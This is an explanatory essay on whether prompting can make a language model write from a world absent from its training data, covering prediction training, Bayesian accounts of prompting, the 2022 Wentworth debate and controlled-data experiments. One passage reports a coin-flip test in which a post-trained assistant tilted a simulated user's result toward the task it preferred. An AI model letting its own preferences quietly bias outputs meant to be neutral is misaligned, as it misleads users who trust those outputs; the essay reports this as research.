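# Can prompting make a language model write from a world absent from its training data?

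## Language models, prompts and what counts as another world

A language model is a computer program that estimates what is likely to come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which their developers train on books, web pages, news, computer code and forum posts. All of that text comes from one world with one history. People also ask the models for writing from other times or histories, such as a letter from 1890, a news report from 2060, or a medical journal from a history in which nobody found penicillin. The results often read well, but their value as evidence depends on how a model produces text and how the requested world differs from the actual one.

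A world here means a history together with the causes that produced it, including its writers. The writers matter most because a model trained on text learns about events only through what people wrote.

### Training by prediction

Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure compares this prediction with the token that did. Suppose the text reads "the patient has a high fever", and after "high" the network gave "fever" a probability of 0.2. The loss on that token is −log 0.2, or about 1.6. At a probability of 0.9 it would have been about 0.1. The procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats this on more text. The loss rewards high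 probability on what people actually wrote, not truth or good prose.

Developers call this phase pre-training, and a model that has gone through only pre-training is a base model. To predict text well, a model has to do more than store sentences. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a long post for the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue reliably only if it has learned how to multiply. The post also shows a base model finishing a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A sensible ending requires some representation of what each character wants and knows.

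To write, the program draws one token from the forecast, adds it to the text and forecasts again. The probability of a whole continuation $y$ after an opening $x$ is therefore a product of single steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

### What a prompt does

The prompt is the opening $x$, and it does not change the model's weights. Prompting conditions the model's distribution on $x$, which means excluding every document that does not begin with $x$ and sampling from the rest. A good prompt excludes many documents, but it cannot add any to which the model gave zero probability.

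What remains is usually a mixture, since the same words can open very different documents. Write $c$ for the situation that produced a text: who was writing, to whom, when and why. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

Suppose a document opens with the words "We regret to inform you that", which are $x$. It could be a letter turning down a job applicant or a railway's notice to passengers, and these are two values of $c$. In this invented example, 3% of all documents are such letters and 2% are such notices. One letter in ten and one notice in twenty open with exactly those words, and no other documents do. Out of 10,000 documents, 30 letters and 10 notices open this way, so $p(c \mid x)$ is 0.75 for the letter and 0.25 for the notice. Now let $y$ be the words "your application", which come next in 60% of those letters and 2% of those notices. These percentages are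 the two values of $p(y \mid x, c)$, so the formula gives the probability that "your application" comes next as 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.02, or about 46%.

Then somebody adds the heading "Platform 4" to the sheet. If that heading is a thousand times more common on notices than on letters, the odds change from 3 to 1 in favour of the letter to about 333 to 1 against it, and the probability of "your application" drops to about 2%. People mostly improve prompts in this way, by adding words that only the wanted situation would have produced. But if the pile had contained no railway notices, no heading would have produced one.

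The formula is an identity of probability theory, true of any model and any way of sorting situations, so it does not by itself show that prompting works through something like it. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued that it does in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They write the sum as an integral and call the situations "concepts". In their example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a base model from 2020, gives "Polish" the highest probability. The prompt is strange text, because a real biography moves on from nationality to occupation, not to another person's name. But the examples share a concept, and every further example counts against its rivals. After $n$ examples, the support for a rival relative to the right concept is $e^{nr}$, where $r$ is the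 log of the prompt's probability under the rival divided by its probability under the right concept, averaged over the $n$ examples. If $r$ settles at −0.5, ten examples leave the rival with less than 1% of the right concept's support. For $r$ to stay negative, each example has to provide more information about the concept than the unnatural transitions between examples remove.

Xie and colleagues then trained small networks on an artificial dataset and found, as the theory predicts, that accuracy rises with the number and length of the examples. Their proof covers documents from a simple kind of random process and a model that has learned that process perfectly, so it is only a guide to how real models behave.

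It also assumes that the concept behind the prompt is already one of the concepts behind the training text. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) explains that when it is not, every concept from pre-training gives the prompt a low probability, and the right one becomes difficult to find. The probabilities over $c$ must still add up to one, so the weight goes to whichever available concepts make the prompt least surprising. The model still produces fluent text, and nothing obvious in it shows that it came from the wrong $c$.

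Which situations are "available" to a model is harder to determine than the formula suggests, because the network stores no list of them. A model can also build a situation from parts that appeared separately in its training text, as it did with Linda and her colleague. So a situation's absence from that text does not by itself mean its probability is zero.

### Base models and assistants

A base model is awkward to use because it continues an instruction as it would any other text. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, a condition in which even a finished assistant behaves much like a base model. The model treated the line as a string inside a programmer's notebook file and continued with the file's technical details instead of writing a poem.

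A simple remedy is for the developer to write the prompt as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, which makes a helpful reply the most probable continuation of the assistant's part. Researchers at Anthropic did this in 2021 with a prompt of fourteen sample conversations. Under Anthropic's *persona selection model*, the assistant at that stage is pure roleplay by a text predictor.

Companies then post-train the model by fine-tuning it on dialogues. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, people or automatic checks score them, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. This matters for anyone who wants text from another world, because post-training changes the model's distribution, whereas a prompt only selects from it. After post-training, the model's output is no longer simply an estimate of how documents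 in the training text continue.

### The simulator picture, and how well it has aged

In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the pseudonymous writer janus published *Simulators*, an essay that still shapes how many people talk about prompting. The blog Astral Codex Ten retold it a few months later. Janus held that GPT-style models resemble the laws of physics, which carry any starting state forward without favoring any outcome. Earlier theorists had expected an advanced AI to be an agent with a goal, a genie that carries out orders or an oracle that answers questions, and janus thought GPT-style models were none of these. The prompt sets the starting state, and the characters in the output belong to the text, much as a person belongs to the physical world without being one of its laws. In one of the essay's anecdotes, a user asks a question and gets a stupid answer, then asks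 how a super-smart AI would answer it and gets a good one. In the formula, the second wording moved the weight to a different $c$.

The comparison with physics implies that a model should be able to continue text from situations nobody was ever in, because a rule learned from some cases also applies to cases that never occurred. Models clearly can do this to some extent. But unlike physical laws, which hold whatever the starting state, many regularities in human writing hold only because history went as it did. Janus acknowledged a version of this problem, which is that different rules can fit the same training text equally well but give different predictions outside it.

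In early 2023, Astral Codex Ten argued that ChatGPT was still only a simulator, which rewards and punishments had confined to a single helpful character. Marks and colleagues accept much of this but are more cautious about the rest. To support the simulator view, they cite research on the networks' internals showing that most of the patterns that represent concepts survive post-training, and that the networks use the same patterns for the assistant as for characters in the training text.

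A coin-flip experiment provides evidence against the strict version. The prompt assigns a harmless sum about dice if the coin lands heads and a program for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails, then breaks off just as the user announces the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It favoured the preferred task across 50 variants, while the underlying base model typically stayed near even odds. Text prediction alone gives no reason to favour heads, so the assistant's preferences had influenced the user's words.

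Nobody has measured how far such leakage goes. The evidence is mixed on whether post-training mostly draws out what models learned in pre-training. Models struggle to learn ciphers that are rare in their pre-training text, yet small models trained on hard chess puzzles seem to acquire the skill from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect heavier post-training to allow more behaviour that does not come from simulated characters. They work on these systems and did not notice their account becoming less accurate during 2025, though this is only an impression.

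The simulator picture is thus a fair description of a base model and a rough one of an assistant. Even if it fit assistants exactly, they would still pose a practical problem. When a user asks for a letter from 1890, the most likely situation behind the reply is a present-day assistant writing a pastiche on request.

### Four things a request can ask for

"Another world" covers requests of very unequal difficulty. Take a letter from a country doctor to a colleague about a patient with pneumonia.

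Someone may ask for the letter as a telegram or in flowery Victorian prose. This changes the style but not the facts of the case, and the training text contains many telegrams, Victorian letters and medical notes.

Another user wants the doctor's letter written as a court judgment, with the pneumonia as defendant. Perhaps no such document exists, but there are many examples of every element, and the model has to combine them. Since only the combination is new, a good result is little evidence of whether the model could supply an element missing from its training data.

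A letter dated 2060 is different because medical writing in the training text varies with its date, which gives the model a trend to extend. But the developers included no text from after a certain date, the knowledge cutoff. The model may extend the trend in wording (stylistic extrapolation) and still miss whatever doctors will have learned by 2060. The same applies to any quantity pushed beyond the range that the training text covers.

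Finally, suppose a prompt asks for a doctor's letter written this year in a world where nobody ever discovered antibiotics. This changes a cause of what doctors write, and the effects run through the whole letter: the prognosis, which operations count as routine, how frightened the family is, and perhaps whether the doctor went into medicine at all. Doctors before the 1940s wrote without antibiotics, but they also had no computers, modern scanners or memory of the decades since. No doctor in the training text wrote from today's world minus that one discovery. Changing a single cause while leaving its own causes untouched is an intervention, whereas a prompt that announces the change only conditions the model's output on more text.

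The boundaries are unclear in practice. A letter from 2060 also comes from a world shaped by different causes, since it follows events that haven't happened yet. A request for writing from 1890 may be easy or hard, depending on how much text from 1890 the model was trained on and whether the user wants the period's style or its ignorance of everything later.

### Why fiction does not close the gap

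The training text includes many novels about other worlds, such as ones where a war ended the other way or a plague never stopped, but the novelists all lived in this world and wrote for readers who live in it too. A novelist who imagines a world without antibiotics draws attention to their absence, because it is the point of the book. A character dies of a scratch, and somebody reflects on how fragile life is. A doctor who lived in that world would not mention the absence, because nobody there would have thought of antibiotics.

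In the formula, "a novelist of our world imagines a doctor without antibiotics" and "a doctor without antibiotics writes to a colleague" are different values of $c$. Training texts that open by announcing that antibiotics were never found are almost all by novelists or essayists, so a prompt with that opening puts most of the weight on values of $c$ with such an author. A 2022 dispute over whether a prompt can reach a counterfactual world at all centered on the difference between imagining a world and writing from within it.

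Fiction is still useful here because a careful novelist may have read a great deal about medicine before penicillin, and a model trained on the novel learns some of that research. The novelist's $c$ is the right one for a reader who wants a good story, but not for one who wants to find out what doctors would have developed instead of penicillin, because the novelist was also guessing.

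## Checking whether the training text varies in the way the request needs

The 2022 dispute began with a plan to get research results early. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, has few researchers and possibly little time. Since a language model can imitate a writer, someone could ask it for a post that a good alignment researcher will write in 2050. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, examined this plan in a 2022 blog post. He thought it was easily the best of the dumb ideas in alignment, but expected only limited progress from it.

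Much of Wentworth's post concerns who would be writing in 2050 if an AI had taken over by then, and how improbable a world the prompt may ask for. Ideally, the researchers would work for decades in a stable environment where no AI takes over, but Wentworth considered that world very different from ours. He also argued, more generally, that prompting alone can't reach a counterfactual world, because a prompt only conditions the model on an opening, while a counterfactual world has a different distribution of text.

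### The exchange in the comments

A commenter asked for evidence, arguing that there is plenty of fiction to train on and that it takes place in counterfactual worlds. (About a third of the roughly 170,000 books that Meta used to train its LLaMA model were fiction.) The commenter added that historical texts and texts by people who were wrong don't describe the present world either. They thought prompting was still clumsy, but that larger models and better methods should improve it. They also questioned the need to specify 2050, and suggested asking instead for a post by a researcher who has spent thirty years in a stable, research-friendly environment.

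Wentworth answered that authors in our world wrote all that fiction, but he wanted the text that someone in a safer world would actually write. Forum members do not know what that text would be, which is why a prediction of it would be useful.

A model given the heading "a post from a researcher in 2050" might continue it as a science fiction story, with a story's plot and tropes, or as a real post that extends current trends to that date. Nobody can set this interpretation directly, but the commenter argues that enough prompting should come close to doing so.

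Wentworth accepted this for the date but not for the safe environment. The forum's posts cover a fairly broad range of years, so a model could plausibly learn how they change over time and extend those changes to later years. But if AI is on track to take over, every training text comes from a world on that track, and no variation in the text could teach a model how people write in a world that is not. If AI is not on that track, he added, the problem disappears. He concluded that no prompt would work, because no string is likely to be followed, in the training distribution, by text from a different world.

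Taken literally, the claim about strings would also rule out extrapolating to 2050, since none of the training text comes from then. Yet Wentworth accepts that a model can extrapolate to that date. His two cases differ in that the date varies from post to post, while the safety of the world does not. The dispute is therefore about what a model can work out about a cause that never varies in the training text.

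### A cause that never varies

Take the country doctors' letters again, and give each one a score $Y$ for how worried it sounds. Zero is neutral, and a negative score is reassuring. Let $S$ be the severity of the illness, in grades 1 to 3, as it would be with antibiotics at hand. Let $W$ be 1 if the letter comes from a world without antibiotics and 0 if it comes from ours. Suppose that

$$Y = 2S + bW$$

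and that $W$ is 0 in every training letter, leaving aside for now the letters from before the 1940s. The training letters then score 2, 4 and 6. Somebody asks for a letter about a grade 2 illness in a world without antibiotics, so $S = 2$ and $W = 1$.

Every value of $b$ fits the training letters perfectly, because $b$ is always multiplied by zero. But different values give very different answers to the request:

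| Value of $b$ | Scores at $W = 0$ | Answer at $S = 2$, $W = 1$ | What the value would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 2, 4, 6 | −1 | Doctors are used to such deaths and write calmly |
| 0 | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | The absence makes no difference to the letter |
| 5 | 2, 4, 6 | 9 | Everyone is more frightened |

Collecting more letters of the same kind does not help. If the training procedure minimises squared error, it changes $b$ in proportion to

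$$\frac{\partial}{\partial b}(Y - 2S - bW)^2 = -2W(Y - 2S - bW)$$

which is zero whenever $W$ is zero. After three letters or three billion, $b$ is still where it started, unless the procedure has some preference of its own. Many procedures favour small weights, which would pull $b$ towards 0. The request would then produce an ordinary letter of today with a different label on it, and it would read perfectly well.

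A real language model has no separate weight for $W$. It processes the words "no antibiotics" using weights shaped by millions of other sentences, so it will make a definite prediction based on what it has learned from texts that seem similar. But the training data had no letter that could be used to correct that prediction.

A single letter from the other world is enough to determine $b$. If it has $S = 1$, $W = 1$ and $Y = 7$, then $2 + b = 7$, so $b$ is 5 and the answer to the request is 9. The letter does not have to be about a grade 2 illness, since the other letters already give the effect of severity. Real letters are noisier, so it would take more than one, but perhaps not very many.

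Now suppose that no such letter exists, but people know that the absence of antibiotics makes every illness one grade worse and affects the letter in no other way. A grade 2 illness becomes grade 3, and letters about grade 3 illnesses score 6, so the answer is 6. No text from $W = 1$ is needed, because the effect of severity on the score comes from the letters and the effect of antibiotics on severity could come from a pharmacology textbook.

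Wentworth is therefore right that a model cannot learn the effect of an unvarying cause from correlation. But it may still be able to infer the effect if a known mechanism connects that cause to something that does vary.

The mechanism has to be complete, though. Suppose the absence of antibiotics also makes doctors less sensitive to death and directly lowers the score by 5. The correct answer is then 1. The training letters would not reveal the error, but a real letter from the other world would. Under the simple mechanism, a letter with $S = 1$ and $W = 1$ should score 4, so the letter that scored 7 would have refuted it.

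### What a better prompt can supply

The commenter hopes better prompting will make a model infer that $W$ is 1 and treat the document as a real letter, not a story. That is necessary, but a model that puts all its probability on $W = 1$ can still have no basis for choosing $b$.

The commenter's list included virtual prompt tokens, which are numbers that a developer feeds into the network in place of words. A search procedure first tunes these numbers to bring out the wanted kind of text. They can help when the model has learned about a situation that no ordinary wording picks out. But the search usually needs samples of the wanted text to score its attempts against, and there are none for a world that nobody has written from.

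Wentworth found an exception to his rule. A prompt could contain a program that simulates some researchers in a safe environment. Since the training text includes code with its output printed below, the right continuation would be whatever the simulated researchers write. He thought this was no help, because finding such a prompt would require first working out how to simulate or predict those researchers without the model. Anyone who had done that could run the program on an ordinary computer.

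In the doctors' case, the short program sets $S$ to 2, $W$ to 1 and $b$ to 5 and prints the result. A model would continue with 9, but only because the user typed the 5.

But a prompt can supply just the link that the training text lacks and leave the rest to the model. For example, a user who knows that illnesses are one grade worse without antibiotics can say so in one sentence, and let the model turn a grade 3 illness into a convincing letter. This works when the missing link is small and someone knows it, but in Wentworth's own case the link is not small and no one knows it.

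### Whether models learn mechanisms at all

A model that had only learned which words go together could not use the sentence about severity. The story about Linda's job recommendation suggested that models learn more than that, and the essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives a general reason to expect it. A writer can put down anything, but a model such as GPT-4 has to predict the exact words, so it has to model the thoughts behind them. For a doctor's letter, these thoughts include what pneumonia does to a patient and what the doctor can do about it.

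This argument is about what training rewards and does not establish what any particular network has learned. Training rewards learning a mechanism only if doing so improves predictions of text from this world. Learning how antibiotics affect an infection improves those predictions because textbooks, case reports and drug trials discuss it constantly. Some of those documents report interventions. In the British trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis, published in 1948, doctors gave one group of patients the drug and bed rest and the other group bed rest alone. Training text provides much less evidence about who would have been drawn to medical school after another eighty years without antibiotics, since no text describes that outcome.

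If a cause never varies in the training text, a larger model that relies on correlation alone can't learn its effects any better than a smaller one. But a larger model may learn more mechanisms and combine them more reliably, so the commenter had some reason to expect improvement with size.

Another reader of Wentworth's post suggested a longer chain of mechanisms. The prompt would condition the model on a run of weather, plausible on each day, that changes turnout in key voting districts. Politicians who favour very strict rules on AI would then win, making a dangerous AI less likely. The training text describes elections held in rain and in sunshine, governments of many kinds and the laws they passed. It doesn't need to include text from the final world as long as the model can infer each link from the one before.

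The weather is a good place to start because almost nothing people do or write in a given year affects whether it rains on election day. A report of rain therefore carries little information about the other causes of the election result, and conditioning on it is close to intervening. But the chain of effects is long, so errors add up. If a model gets each of four links right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole chain right only 41% of the time. The training data probably also covers the later links less well, since there are far more reports on turnout than on the effects of worldwide AI law.

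### Fiction, mistakes and old documents

The commenter named fiction, mistaken texts and historical texts as evidence of other worlds, and these kinds of text differ a good deal in what they can show about $b$.

Suppose a novelist in our world invents the letter with $S = 1$, $W = 1$ and $Y = 7$. The simple mechanism is true, and a real letter would have scored 4. A model that treats the invented letter as real sets $b$ to 5 and answers the request with 9, when the right answer is 6. The model had no basis for any answer before it read the novel, and the novel led it to a wrong one. A model that recognises the novelist avoids this error but learns only how novelists handle the subject, which was Wentworth's complaint.

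In a small test described in *☞ Alternate Histories and GPT-3*, Arbesman gave GPT-3 short summaries of alternate-history stories from Wikipedia and had it elaborate the history that followed from a different outcome to a war or from a historical figure never being born. Each story of this kind departs from our world at one small point, and the stories differ from each other in many ways, so a model has plenty of variation to learn from. Because that variation is only among stories, the output can show which consequences authors tend to draw from a lost war, which may be all that somebody writing such a story needs.

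Mistaken texts can be better evidence than fiction, because what people write depends on what they believe. In November 1948 the *Chicago Daily Tribune* printed the headline "Dewey Defeats Truman" before the votes were in, and Truman won. The journalists believed Dewey had won rather than imagining it, so their paper is a real example of how the press would have reported his victory that morning. It provides no evidence of how a Dewey presidency would have affected later newspapers through laws and appointments that never happened.

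The same reasoning applies to any cause that works only through the writer's beliefs. Someone who wrongly thinks no treatment exists will write a despairing letter much like one from a world without the treatment. But if the patient then recovers for reasons that puzzle the writer, the second letter will differ from one written in that world.

Old documents come from people who really did live without antibiotics. They are the best of the commenter's examples, but they bring another difficulty. Let $V$ be 1 for a world without computers and modern scanners, and let it have its own effect on the letter:

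$$Y = 2S + bW + cV$$

Today's letters have $W = V = 0$ and letters from 1890 have $W = V = 1$. An old letter with $S = 1$ and $Y = 7$ shows that $b + c = 5$, but not how the 5 divides between $b$ and $c$. That is enough for a request for an 1890 letter about a grade 2 illness, because both causes are present and the score is $4 + 5 = 9$. But a letter from today's world without antibiotics has $W = 1$ and $V = 0$, so its score is $4 + b$. This is 9 if $b = 5$ and $c = 0$, 4 if $b = 0$ and $c = 5$, and −1 if $b = -5$ and $c = 10$. These answers are all still possible, just as they were without the old letters.

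Separating the two effects requires training text in which one occurs without the other. Some such text exists. For example, a doctor today may write about an infection that resists every available drug, with a scan of the patient's lungs on the screen. This is closer to the wanted letter than anything from 1890, but it is still from our world, written by someone who trained in hospitals that had antibiotics and who regards the case as an exception.

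### When the cause brings company

Even a cause that varies in the present-day world can mislead, because places that differ in one way usually differ in others. In a hypothetical set of 100 clinics, 80 are rich and 20 are poor. Nine poor clinics and one rich clinic have run out of antibiotics. For a grade 2 illness, letters from the nine poor clinics score 9, and letters from the rich one score 6.

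A prompt which mentions only that the clinic has no antibiotics will mostly produce letters from a poor clinic, since nine out of ten such clinics are poor. If every clinic writes equally often, the average score is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.7. But somebody who wants to know what would happen if antibiotics vanished everywhere does not want the clinics to become poorer as well. An intervention leaves 80 of them rich. Writing $Z$ for a clinic's wealth and "do" for an intervention, the average becomes

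$$E[Y \mid do(W=1)] = \sum_z p(z)\, E[Y \mid W=1, Z=z]$$

or 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.6. Part of the worry in the first set of letters was about money.

A user can get the second answer with some work, by prompting for letters from poor clinics without antibiotics, prompting separately for letters from rich clinics without them, and weighting the results 20 to 80. This assumes that wealth is the only thing that affects both the supply of antibiotics and the tone of the letters, and that the user has thought of it. It also relies entirely on the one rich clinic without antibiotics. If that clinic had kept its supplies, no letters would support the figure of 6, and the model would have to fill in the number from elsewhere.

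Besides, 6.6 only applies to clinics that run short in a world that has antibiotics, where a doctor can still send the patient to a city hospital. If nobody had ever discovered the drugs, the city hospital would have none either, surgeons would have avoided some operations, and governments might have spent more on preventing infection. Comparing today's clinics can't show these effects, because they would reach every clinic at once.

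### Why a date is easier, but not easy

Wentworth's concession about 2050 also needs some care. A range of dates in the training text shows how writing changed within that range. It does not show that the same change continues. Put the date in place of severity, so that periods 1, 2 and 3 gave scores of 2, 4 and 6. The rule $Y = 2S$ fits, and so does

$$Y = 2S + k(S-1)(S-2)(S-3)$$

for any $k$, since the added part is zero in all three periods. In period 4 the simple rule gives 8, while the longer rule with $k = 1$ gives 14. Choosing between them takes an assumption that the trend is smooth, or some knowledge of what drives it.

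A smooth trend may be a reasonable assumption for the forum's vocabulary or post length over a few years, but it is a poor one for the content of its research, because a single result can change what everyone works on. However, Wentworth wrote only that a model "could" learn to extrapolate the date, and he said elsewhere in his post that nearer dates were safer to ask for.

### The safe world again

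Nobody writing today knows whether an AI will take over in 2045, so whatever makes a world safe can affect today's posts only through things that already exist, such as how hard the technical problem is, what governments require or how cautious the companies are. Some of these vary across the training text, even though it all comes from one world. Laws differ between countries, for example, and some laboratories accept more risk than others.

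The commenter's alternative request benefits from this variation. The training text includes plenty of writing by mathematicians and historians who had spent thirty years in a quiet institute, as well as by alignment researchers after only two years. A model might combine these into a convincing picture of how a settled, unhurried alignment researcher writes.

It would still lack anything such researchers had found out in those thirty years, and those findings were the purpose of the plan. No text contains them and no known mechanism leads to them. A capable model might reach some of them by reasoning from what people already know, but then the user could have given it the problem directly, without mentioning a safe world. So Wentworth was right about his own example, though his claim that no usable prompt exists is too strong for requests with a smaller gap.

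### Questions to ask of a request

These questions should come before work on a prompt's wording. They can be hard to answer, since companies rarely publish their training text and guesses about it can be badly wrong. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers have used, lacked Twitter because the site blocked its crawler. Where the training text is available, some of it is worth reading.

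1. Which causes of the writing differ between the wanted world and ours? The list should include what the writers know and fear and what they take for granted. For a doctor without antibiotics, the drug itself is only the first entry.
2. For each cause, did people write under more than one value of it, or did they only write about the other value? Letters from 1890 pass, and so does the *Tribune*, for the first morning. Novels do not.
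3. Does the cause ever vary while the things that the request holds fixed stay the same? If antibiotics and scanners always arrive together, old letters cannot say what either one does alone.
4. Is the wanted value within the range that the training text covers? If not, what reason is there to think that the trend continues?
5. Where the variation is missing, does a known mechanism connect the cause to something that does vary, and is it the only connection? If the user knows the mechanism and the training text may not contain it, it belongs in the prompt.
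6. What would the model write if it ignored the condition? In the example that answer was 4. An output that looks the same with the condition and without it is no evidence that the model used the condition, although a cause may of course make no difference.

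## What experiments with controlled training data show

When a language model writes a convincing letter from a world without antibiotics, it is hard to tell whether the model worked out the consequences of the change or recalled them from a novel. Some researchers avoid this problem by training small models on data they have chosen themselves. They leave something out, such as a phrase pattern, a kind of task or any score above a certain level, and then prompt the model for it.

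### Removing a construction from English

English allows phrases such as "a beautiful five days in Texas", which are odd because "a" usually goes with a single thing and numbers usually come before adjectives. Linguists call this the AANN construction, after its article, adjective, numeral and noun. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) tested whether a model can learn the construction without seeing any examples of it.

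The training text was BabyLM, a collection of 100 million words, an amount a person might encounter. An automatic search found 2,448 AANNs in it, about 0.02% of all utterances. Some models were trained on the full collection and others on a version without the sentences containing AANNs. Other text was repeated in that version so that every model trained on the same amount.

The test had 2,027 new phrases, each with four broken versions. For "a whopping ninety pages", the broken versions would be "a ninety whopping pages", "whopping ninety pages", "a ninety pages" and "a whopping pages". A model passed an item only if it scored the proper phrase above all four. The score compares the model's probability for a phrase with what word frequencies alone would give, so common words bring no advantage. Random guessing would pass 6.25% of items.

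Models trained on the full collection passed 70% of the items, and models that had never seen an AANN passed 47%. Direct examples helped, but models without them still passed about two-thirds as many items. Simple programs that only count runs of two or four words passed none.

The search might have missed some AANNs, so the researchers added 300 scrambled phrases to the training text to simulate 300 missed examples. The results hardly changed. In another version, they replaced every AANN with a scrambled order, such as "ninety whopping a pages". Models trained on that text passed 37% of the items for the scrambled order. Although they had seen it over two thousand times, they learned it less well than other models learned the real AANN order, which those models had never seen.

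Further removals showed that the ability came from common English sentences that treat a measured amount as one thing, as in "five miles is a long way to go". Removing these sentences as well made unseen AANNs 36.5% less likely on average. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, although they look more like AANNs. A larger random removal also had a smaller effect than removing the measured amounts. The sentences with measured amounts gave the models the kind of link that the severity of an illness provides in the doctors' letters.

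The researchers also split the AANNs into two halves of 1,224, one with more varied words in the open slots. Models generally learned the construction better from the more varied half, though varying only the numerals made little difference.

### What later removals found

*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) applied the same method to many constructions from a standard grammar test. Accuracy did not fall much after removal, either for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, or for LSTMs, an older type. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) found no consistent effect from removing direct examples. Results improved for one kind of question, perhaps because the removed sentences were unusually complicated.

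*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) looked for the sentences that teach a construction without containing it. It used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence changed a model's predictions. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, it removed the 60,000 sentences that seemed to give the most indirect help and retrained the models. Accuracy always fell further than after a random removal of the same size.

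Some doubt remains about how much of this is real generalisation. *Under the Influence* (2026), which filtered out up to 5.6 billion tokens in its own experiments, cites a study that inserted invented words instead. Models learned how an invented word behaves from direct examples, such as the word followed by "loves herself", but not from indirect ones. Success after filtering may therefore depend partly on traces the filter missed.

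Models also recover grammar more easily than meaning. Anyone who hears "he can't afford a car, let alone a house" understands that houses cost more. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) found that models trained on BabyLM learned the grammatical form of "let alone" but showed no sensitivity to this kind of ranking. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) calls earlier findings on rare constructions mixed, since small models often learn the form without the meaning, though its title gives a more favourable conclusion. Misra and Mahowald tested only form, so their result is closer to getting the style of a doctor's letter right than to getting the prognosis right.

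Removal experiments are also limited because deleting sentences does not change the world that produced the rest. The people who wrote the other BabyLM sentences spoke an English that has AANNs, and their treatment of five miles as one distance may be part of the same habit. Similarly, training text with every mention of antibiotics deleted would still describe routine hip replacements and parents who are not frightened by a sore throat. A capable model might infer from these that some such drug exists, and it would then be recovering our world rather than writing from another one.

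### Solving regression tasks that were not in the data

In another group of experiments, the prompt contains pairs of numbers, $x$ and $y$, and a task is the rule that connects them. In the simplest version, the rule is a slope $w$, and each $y$ is $wx$ plus a little noise. Given several pairs and a new $x$, the network must predict the new $y$.

Suppose the training data covered only slopes of 1 and 3, and a prompt gives the pairs (1, 5) and (2, 10), which come from a slope of 5. A predictor that considers only the trained slopes gives each one a weight of

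$$\text{weight of } w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i x_j)^2\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. The squared errors add up to 80 for slope 1 and 20 for slope 3, so slope 3 gets practically all the weight. For an input of 3 it predicts 9, when the right answer is 15. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method that allows any slope but leans slightly towards zero, estimates 25/5.25, or about 4.8, and predicts 14.3.

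The first predictor does what Xie and colleagues' account of prompts implies when the right concept is missing. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested whether real networks behave this way. Each task had eight slopes, and each prompt had up to 16 examples. They varied the number of different tasks in the training data (task diversity) while keeping the total amount of data the same.

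With up to about 64 tasks, the networks behaved like the first predictor, doing very well on trained tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, they moved towards ridge regression. The decisive change came between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that range, more training data per task made a network rely more on the tasks it had memorised. Above it, more data per task brought the network closer to ridge regression, and it solved new tasks about as well as possible.

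This is surprising because memorising the trained tasks would have given a lower training loss. The networks solved new tasks because they did not reach the best possible predictor for their training data. The training tasks also did not need to fill the space of possible tasks. When the number of slopes increased from 8 to 16 and then to 32, the threshold roughly doubled each time, although the volume of possible tasks grows exponentially.

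### Failing outside the trained families

A few months later, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) reported seemingly opposite results in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*. They trained networks on several families of functions, then tested them on functions outside those families.

One network was trained on both straight lines and waves. Given examples from either family, it continued the pattern, and having to identify the family from the prompt alone barely reduced its accuracy. But when the examples came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, its predictions were erratic if both contributed substantially. If one dominated, the network approximated the sum with a function from that family.

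The network failed more gradually on waves of unusual frequency. The average frequency in training was 1, and only about 100 of a billion training examples fell below 0.01 or above 5. The network handled fairly rare frequencies but broke down as they approached those limits. Even among straight-line rules with 20 slopes, networks trained only on rules with two nonzero slopes did poorly on rules with 20, and vice versa.

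The results are compatible because "new" means something different in each experiment. Raventós and colleagues drew their test tasks from the same bell-shaped distribution as the training tasks. Every slope had taken thousands of values in training, positive and negative, so a new task only combined such values in a new way. If one slope had been zero in every training task, training would have rewarded the network for ignoring that input, however many tasks there were.

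In the experiments by Yadlowsky and colleagues, no training sequence combined a line and a wave. Models did learn the AANN construction, which was also a combination missing from their training data, but other English phrases showed how its parts fit together. Nothing in the line-and-wave data showed that one function can be added to another.

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) measured how widely training tasks must spread for a network to solve tasks outside their range. A task's slopes define a direction, which can be pictured as a point on a globe. The training tasks came from a cap around the north pole, and the test tasks came from around the south pole. Networks trained on a small cap failed the test tasks, but they succeeded once the cap extended about 120 degrees from the north pole. This threshold barely changed with the number of slopes per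 task.

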